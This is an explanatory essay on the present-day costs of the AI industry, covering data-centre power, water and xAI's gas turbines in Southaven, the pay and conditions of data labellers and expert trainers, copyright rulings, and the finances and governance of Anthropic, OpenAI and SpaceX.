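The cost of electricity is unlikely to stop employers from replacing workers with AI agents, as AI companies want them to. Bahi puts a developer's day of work with coding agents at 2,150 Wh, which would cost about 36 cents at US household prices. If agents used that much electricity every day for each of 100 million office workers, they would draw an average of about 9 GW, roughly a seventh of what Gartner expects all data centres to draw in 2026. Agents that replaced people entirely would probably run for longer and use more.

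### Who pays for the power

Data centres can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for other customers. Suppose a grid costs 100 a year to run and its customers use 100 units, so each unit costs 1. A data centre then connects and uses another 20 units.

If the grid has spare capacity and the extra power costs only 10, a cost of 110 is spread over 120 units, and the price falls to about 0.92 per unit. If the utility has to spend 40 on new plants and lines, the price rises to about 1.17. If the utility spends the 40 but the data centre never opens, the original customers pay 1.40 per unit.

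The IEA makes the same point about real grids, and warns that data centres are unusually likely to cause the bad outcomes because they arrive faster than utilities can build and often request larger connections at first than they need. Regulators can prevent much of the harm by charging data centres for the equipment they require. In the example, everyone else's price would stay at 1 if the data centre paid the whole 40.

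The clearest American case so far is PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic states. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is high, and sets the price by auction. The price for 2025–26 was more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, including some that were only forecast. That is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay much of it.

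In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres were so far paying their share. But it found that their growth could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly electricity bill by 2040. Fuel prices and the replacement of old lines also affect bills, so anger about bills doesn't prove that a particular data centre raised them.

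### Disputed figures on water and carbon

Both sides have published misleading numbers about water. Google's paper gives 0.26 millilitres for its median prompt, about five drops. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 650,000 litres, or about a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. But the figure covers only cooling at the data centre. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that in 2023, generating electricity for American data centres consumed about twelve times as much water as cooling them did.

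Many critics' figures are too high. Academics estimated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would use half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 answers, including the water used at power stations. People often misquote this as half a litre per question. They also kept citing a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request long after later studies had put the figure nearer 0.3 Wh.

The best-known error is in *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao. According to the book, a data centre that Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the people living there. The blogger Andy Masley noticed a mix-up between litres and cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Hao traced the mistake to an official document and corrected it. Smaller errors are also common. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* complains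 that AI's defenders are dishonest about its harms, but one reader pointed out that the post cited projections for 2030 as if they were current emissions.

Water use can still be a problem locally. American data centres evaporated about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, roughly what 160,000 households use in a year. That is a small amount for the whole country, but a data centre might noticeably affect the supply of a small town with a falling water table. What matters to the town is how much water one building would take from its supply in a dry summer, which can't be worked out from national totals or figures per prompt.

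A data centre's carbon emissions depend on where its electricity comes from, and the reported figure also depends on how the company counts emissions. Google lowers its carbon figure per prompt to reflect the clean power it buys, even though its data centres draw from grids that also use gas and coal. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity, so critics who call AI a leading cause of climate change are exaggerating. It would also be roughly what Britain emits in a year, enough to make climate targets harder to meet.

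### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Companies that can't get power from the grid fast enough have started to generate their own. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The most bitter dispute over on-site generation involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

In 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. To run it, the company brought in as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15.

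The measurements from Memphis conflict. In June 2025 the city tested the air at a few places over two days and found no dangerous levels of pollution, but it didn't test for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since the data centre opened. Satellites measure the gas through the whole atmosphere, not just in the air residents breathe, and peak levels can rise much more than the average.

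A second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but most of its power comes from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI began with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings. By July state regulators had counted 69, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, puts their capacity at about 1,775 MW, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. That is about 70 times the power needed for the year of ChatGPT messages.

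Taylor Logsdon lives near the plant in a house she bought for $79,000. She told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake, and she doesn't think the family could afford to move. Gaffney compared the sound to "a plane taking off and never leaving" and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. About 94% of residents within five miles of the site on the Tennessee side are Black, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026).

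The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, lists what 27 of the turbines could emit in a year, including more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are estimates of what the turbines could release at full capacity, not measurements of what people have breathed in. The alleged figures for the larger plant have risen to over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

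xAI's defence is that Mississippi told it no permit was necessary. In July 2025 the state regulator classed the turbines as mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and as temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the case. As Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI this, but held that the court didn't have to agree and that the plant was not a mobile source.

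Brown hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The company has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Residents have sued separately over the noise and the value of their homes. xAI and SpaceX say the residents' suit rests on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

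Even if xAI loses, it may have gained financially by not waiting for a permit. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, penalties for a full year could reach about $1.2 billion. Gaffney quotes an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The turbines can generate 495 MW, so they could support annual revenue of around $3 billion or more even if many were spares.

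The company's defenders brought AI's capabilities into the case. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", as Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* reports. A Pentagon official declared that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of only four proprietary models advanced enough for national-security work. The court turned down the department's request on 19 October. The national-security argument gets stronger as Grok improves, but whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit doesn't depend on how good Grok is.

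### What towns voted for

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month halts on building. They rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres, such as a proposal to open land in Boulder City, Nevada, to them.

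The result was lopsided, but it isn't a national poll. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 wins were on non-binding questions. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a data centre. The reasons people gave were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises pollution and the years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers.

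The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The council had already rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre, which the measure wouldn't have affected (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the result was not a simple referendum on data centres. Residents who had campaigned for the measure blamed its defeat on the campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

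The industry won a clearer victory on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. Voters there approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was about the financing, not directly about whether to build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The deal includes a "payment in lieu of taxes", an agreed sum that the company pays the city instead of the usual property tax.

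Developers usually answer local opposition by promising jobs and tax revenue, and the tax argument is the better one. Virginia's audit commission looked at five places with established data centres and found that the centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. A county at the top of that range can pay for schools with money that would otherwise come from residents. But towns often compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, which reduce this benefit.

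The jobs that data centres create are mostly temporary. The commission found that a typical large data centre in Virginia needed up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but about 50 once it was running, which is very few for such an expensive building. Some of the companies that rent these buildings hope to sell AI that does the work of far more than 50 people.

### Whether better AI would change the costs

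The noise from the turbines in Southaven doesn't depend on whether Grok's answers are right. Objections to the local effects of data centres therefore pass both the present-harm test and the evidence test more easily than most other objections to AI companies.

Better engineering has greatly reduced the energy each AI task uses. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and the IEA estimates that energy per AI task has lately been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold while total use rose by half, the machines must have done about fifteen times as many tasks, or moved on to tasks that need more energy. Both seem to have happened. Economists have known this pattern since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines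 had led Britain to burn more coal.

More capable AI therefore tends to raise total electricity use, because people give more tasks to agents that can complete them. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 GW, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. In this respect the environmental objection gets stronger as AI improves.

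If AI fell short of expectations, it would be costly in a different way. Investors would stop paying for new data centres, and electricity demand would level off. But utilities would already have built lines and power stations for customers who no longer wanted them, and households could end up paying 40% more for the same electricity.

As AI becomes more useful, companies can also point to more benefits to weigh against the harms of data centres. The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. This is a potential saving rather than a forecast, because it depends on industries adopting AI far more widely. The IEA also thinks that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the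 saving. Much of the disagreement over whether critics' case weakens as AI improves is about how much weight to give such benefits.

The benefits would do little for Logsdon unless some of them reached Southaven. SpaceX could also address her complaint for less than it would cost to build better AI, by fitting pollution controls, obtaining permits, quietening the plant and compensating the neighbours, or by waiting for grid power. It could then go on building AI to do other people's jobs, and anyone who objected to that goal would have as much reason to object as before.

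## The people whose work trains the models

The people who write, label and grade AI's training material bear part of the burden of making it, just as people who live near data centres bear part of the burden of running it. Some of these workers earn hundreds of dollars an hour and others earn less than two. Most of the people whose books and pictures were used to train the models earned nothing from it.

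### How human work enters a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from websites and books. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. AI companies have bought licences from some publishers, but they took most of this material without asking or paying.

A model at this stage writes fluently but may repeat harmful text from its training data. To fix this, companies pay data workers to label, write, rate or filter training material. Workers who help build a filter read passages and mark the ones that describe, say, sexual abuse. A smaller model learns from these labels to recognise similar passages, and the company uses it to screen the training text and the chatbot's answers.

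Other workers compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Training on ratings made chatbots sound helpful, but a pleasant answer about tax law can still be wrong. Programming was easier to train for, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. Most other professional work can't be tested automatically. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to write the tests, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of journalist Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York magazine.

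A lawyer might invent a task, such as ending a shop's lease, and write a scoring guide for it. The guide could give three points for citing the right clause and two for the correct notice period, and take off five for an invented court case. The model attempts the task many times, another model marks the attempts using the guide, and training makes the first model more likely to use the approaches that scored well.

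### OpenAI's labellers in Kenya

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Around three dozen workers there read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and labelled them for a filter that became part of ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, used payslips and internal documents to show that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that the fee also covered premises, benefits and managers, and that workers could take home up to $3.74.

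The workers and Sama also disagree about working conditions. Workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama said therapists were available at any time.

The pay was close to local norms, since the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had defended its pay levels by arguing that much higher wages would distort the local labour market, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's record of a later lawsuit. But paying three dozen people more could hardly distort that market. OpenAI put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would cover 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Raising take-home pay from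 $2 to $6 for those hours would have added about $48,000 before tax, and within a year OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect illegal images. Not all the workers were relieved, and one told Perrigo they had replied to managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for working with explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

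### Lawsuits, a union and a liquidation

Most lawsuits since then concern Facebook moderation. Sama also did this work in Nairobi, and it exposes workers to similar material. One suit accused Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, of forced labour and human trafficking, because job adverts hadn't warned applicants what they would see. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". In another case, Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. A judge rejected that argument in April 2023, and a month later more than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

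Kenya's government also wanted to keep the outsourcing firms. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 technology workers petitioned against a bill that they said put foreign investment ahead of their rights. In the petition, they claimed that the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

The disputes worsened in 2026. In March the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, complained to the country's data protection office about Meta's camera glasses. The complaint cited an investigation by two Swedish newspapers and a Kenyan journalist, which found that Sama's labellers had seen wearers' recordings of bathroom visits, sex and bank cards (BAKE, *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*). In April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta had ended its contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi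 staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). The labour-rights group Equidem accused Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harms (*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*). By November Sama was liquidating its assets and blaming the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

Workers who win a case against Sama may now have little to collect. The Oversight Lab objects to this arrangement, in which workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays out of reach (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Thirty former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). But the lawsuits also hurt workers, if Sama is right that the cases helped to close it.

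Pay doesn't seem to have improved much. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers with the Data Labelers Association, a group of about 1,100 workers. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main platform or employer, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). In 2021 the basic salary of Sama's junior labellers was 21,000 shillings, before bonuses. Most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living costs plus the internet, power and insurance that self-employed workers have to buy. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The sample is small, and people volunteered for it during mass layoffs, so these figures may be worse than average.

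The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that the work had damaged his marriage. There has been some progress. CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects.

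Sama said its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, and that it wanted them to move on to other jobs within two years. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) questions whether they moved on. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry don't value his experience.

### Lawyers at $400 an hour

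The professionals who write tasks and scoring guides earn far more. Mercor, founded in 2023 and worth $10 billion by 2025, recruits them for AI companies, which have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights lawyers $400.

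Average earnings are probably much lower. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and it pays contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report that Moneywise cites. That averages roughly $470 a week each, less than five hours' work at $100 an hour. Most of them either do this as a sideline or earn well below the advertised rates.

| What people contribute | Who does it | Pay | Terms |
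|---|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures | Writers, artists, anyone who posts online | Usually nothing | Companies mostly didn't ask |
| Labels for filters | Outsourced workers, such as those in Kenya | $1.32 to $2 an hour in 2021–22 | A contractor employs them |
| Ratings of answers | Outsourced workers and professionals | From Kenyan wages to professional rates | Often short contracts or pay per task |
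| Tasks and scoring guides | Lawyers, doctors, programmers, writers | $45 to $400 an hour in adverts | Self-employed, with secrecy agreements |

High pay doesn't make the work secure. Dzieza followed Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to AI and then answered an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewed her, and Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She joined hundreds of people writing questions, ideal answers and scoring guides for a customer nobody would name. She enjoyed the work and began saving for a flat. The work stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the customer's project was over.

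Some trainers say that Mercor treats them as employees while classifying them as independent contractors, who have fewer legal protections. Moneywise reports that several open cases concern this, and that some trainers complain about surveillance. Workers also worry about who owns what they write. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports Mercor's response that its contract covers a person's own writing or code only if they choose to use it in a project.

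### Training your own replacement

Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, joked to friends, "I'm training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. Critics think there is something wrong with paying people to make themselves unnecessary, especially when they have already lost work to AI.

An obvious reply is that these workers are adults who chose well-paid work. Mercor's contractors told a columnist that the pay was excellent (Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026)). Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models when business is slow, finds the work rewarding. She doubts that AI will replace lawyers but is less sure about legal assistants.

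This is a good reply to complaints from the trainers, but a weak one to complaints from their colleagues. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, and an AI company pays 1,000 of them $20,000 each to teach a model their work. The model then reduces pay across the profession by an average of $1,000 a year. The trainers have received $20 million, and the profession loses $100 million in the first year. Yet each trainer had good reason to accept, because the company would otherwise have hired someone else, and the trainer would have lost the $1,000 a year without receiving the $20,000.

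Clients would gain from the lower prices, so the example doesn't prove that the trade does more harm than good. But it shows why individual consent can't settle the matter and why the profession would have to bargain as a group, as the Hollywood writers did.

Some workers have no choice about whether their work is recorded to train AI models. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to give its models examples of how people use computers. When asked about opting out, its chief technology officer said this wasn't possible on a work laptop, according to The Verge, as quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Meta trained any model on the recordings.

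The objection depends on the training succeeding. If models never learned to practise law, a few thousand lawyers would have made good money and their colleagues would have lost nothing. If the models do learn, the trainers lose their income too. According to Longreads' summary, Dzieza concludes that each job lasts only until a machine can imitate it. AI companies, including Mechanize with its simulated workplaces, are trying to bring that about.

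### Authors, artists and the courts

Authors and artists make two claims that people often confuse. The consent claim is that a company used their work without permission, and the competition claim is that the resulting model produces substitutes for it. A company could train an image generator only on pictures it had licensed, and illustrators whose work it never used would still lose customers. If another company copied a million novels without permission to train a model that wrote gibberish, the novelists would have a consent claim but would lose no sales.

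American courts have so far been more receptive to the complaint about copying than to the wider complaint about training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, because this was "fair use", the exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for certain purposes. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

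The settlement paid for piracy, not for training. Alsup's ruling suggests that Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought and scanned one second-hand copy of each book. The settlement therefore supports the consent claim less than its size implies.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case. Chhabria found that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but wrote that authors with better evidence could often win, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had dismissed this argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing authors. But a model can write books far faster than any of those children could, which weakens the comparison. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Delaware had ruled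 against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training material. The High Court in London decided that Stability AI's image generator did not contain copies, and rejected most of the claims by Getty Images, a stock-photo agency. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and so infringed copyright. In October 2026, Getty planned to file for bankruptcy to restructure billions of dollars of debt, while AI image generators were threatening its business (Techweez's *Getty Images Files for Bankruptcy as AI Disrupts Stock Photography* (2026)). Because of the debt, it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the planned bankruptcy.

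### Better models and synthetic data

If OpenAI had scrapped ChatGPT in 2022, the Kenyan labellers would have earned the same wages and had the same nightmares. The low pay, the damage to health and the use of work without consent had already happened by the time the work was done, so objections to them pass the present-harm and evidence tests. They also do better than most objections on the trade-off test. OpenAI called the labelling necessary to make its tools safe, and a filter that protects a billion users is a large benefit, but OpenAI could have had the same filter and paid the labellers properly.

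The competition claim is different because it gets stronger as models improve. In 2021, few novelists had reason to fear competition from a language model. An author who gave full permission then might still have reason to object to what models can do now.

AI companies increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text or ratings that other models produce. This could spare people from reading descriptions of child abuse. It doesn't resolve authors' objection to the copying of their books, because the model that writes the synthetic text usually learned from those books, so a second model trained on its output still depends on the copying. Using synthetic data also doesn't compensate anyone for past work.

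Synthetic data could end the harm to data workers by eliminating their jobs. Mwaura has spent eight years learning skills that only AI companies and their contractors pay for, and he already doesn't know whether he will have work in two months. When Sama stopped labelling for OpenAI in 2022, Sama's workers asked how they would support their families, and they would have faced the same problem if a model had taken over their work.

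## The power AI companies hold now

The data workers in Kenya and the residents of Southaven both challenged companies with far more money, and in Southaven the US government sided with the company. AI companies already have this power, whatever their models later do to jobs, and critics can measure much of it in dollars, contracts and votes.

### How money turns into power

An AI company needs computers and data to train a leading model, and investors' money to pay for the computers. A leading model attracts customers, who come to rely on it. Their payments encourage investors to put in more money, and the company or its backers spend some of their wealth on influencing the law. A newcomer has to compete for investors, computers, data and customers against leaders that already have them.

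Anthropic is the easiest company to follow because it had to publish its finances before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private sale. It needs that much because it has promised to spend even more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing included $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, equal to about six years of revenue at the current rate.

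Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, which reduces the financing Anthropic can ask it for later by $10 billion. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for the equipment, and has now bought about $1 billion of its shares. Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. That is more than a fifth of Anthropic's current revenue.

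Competing at this level is expensive. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion, though those figures cover its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI.

The spending does bring in customers. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. It is harder to tell how much they depend on Anthropic. A law firm that has built its routines around Claude could probably switch to a rival model within months. But if it has also dismissed the people who used to do the work, it can't easily stop using AI, so it may depend more on the AI industry than on any one company.

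Political influence costs little by comparison. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, less than three hours of its current revenue, to a group that wants more regulation. The two groups partly offset each other, and the side with more money doesn't always win, as the November votes on data centres showed. But hardly anyone who stands to lose a job to AI can spend $20 million on an election.

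### Power, not progress

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, made the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). It wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. If the industry continues on its present course, the institute expects much of the public to lose its say and workers' skills to be devalued, "whether or not the technology even works well".

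Part of its evidence is that the same few companies remain dominant. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed likely to disrupt the market. Two years later, the institute's list of key companies was Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two relied on backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

The rest of the evidence is about how powerful people use AI on everyone else. The AI Now Institute points to companies that use personal data to set individual prices and wages, and to states that give up billions of dollars in tax to attract data centres. It also points to DOGE, the team under Elon Musk that cut US government agencies in 2025 and said AI could find savings and detect fraud. According to the institute, neither the team nor its technology was up to the task, but the cuts went ahead.

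DOGE is a good example of harm that didn't need capable AI, but a weaker example of AI companies' power, because DOGE got its authority from the president and could have made the same cuts with a spreadsheet. Personalised wages are a similarly weak example, because they give power to the employer who sets them, which usually isn't an AI company. The institute itself says that these systems concentrate power among those who deploy them. Its evidence therefore better supports a broad complaint about who gets to use AI on whom than a complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

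The institute also called the AI boom a bubble and wrote that no profitable uses existed or were "even on the horizon". This has not held up well. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge.

This mistake doesn't weaken the argument about power, since a company with 14 times the revenue has, if anything, more power. But it does affect the institute's strategy, which was based on the view that the companies' power was "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Campaigners who expected the bubble to burst and weaken the companies now face richer opponents.

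### Who controls the companies

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the special share would let them keep control even if they gave away nearly all of their stakes. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow the public's, and the share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

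However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board. The share that gives the trustees their vote carries no financial stake. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. A fifth seat is empty. The trustees can restrain the founders, which most technology companies don't let anyone do, but none of them represents workers and the public can't vote them out. Amazon and Google, the biggest corporate investors, hold mostly non-voting shares, so they have less formal control than the size of their investments would imply.

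The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares when this arrangement began in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The other owners appoint no directors, so Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, confuses ownership with control when he argues that the foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

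Ebrahim's stronger criticism is that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI planned to have one more director serve only on the foundation's board within a year, which would help only slightly. The foundation does have real powers on paper, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain concluded in its *November Update* that these include stopping OpenAI from releasing a model on safety grounds. The group also wanted to see whether the foundation would behave like a charity. At the end of 2025 the foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, and it had given about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had held the shares in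 their new form for only two months.

Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had already bought the social network X, so he controls all three. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus describes ordinary shares with one vote each and a second class with ten votes each. Someone who owns just over one-eleventh of a company in ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else put together if the others hold ordinary shares. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing. Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect most of the board by themselves.

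| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Share 49.9% of the votes on most other matters |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which chooses all of them | Own most of the company without appointing anyone |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Vote, but not outvote Musk |

Giving outside shareholders more votes wouldn't obviously help workers, because shareholders usually want companies to sell as much as they can. A founder or trustee can at least turn down a profitable product. Workers who lose their jobs have no vote under any of these arrangements.

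### Rivals, free models and cheaper AI

The AI industry is competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have leading models of similar quality, and xAI and Meta spend heavily to keep up. This competition is a good reason to doubt that one company will soon control AI, and it protects customers, who can switch to a rival. It does little for a worker whose employer is choosing between three products that could all do the worker's job. Some of the rivals also have financial ties, since Google owns part of Anthropic and Musk's company rents computers to Anthropic.

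Free models are a stronger check. The best models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best that companies sell, so a company that raised its prices sharply or cut off its customers would drive many of them to a free alternative. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, though, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development. Free models also do nothing to stop AI from replacing workers, since an accountant who loses her job to software is no better off if the software was free.

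Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Falling prices show that the companies can't simply charge what they like. Customers get much of the benefit, but lower prices also make it cheaper to replace people.

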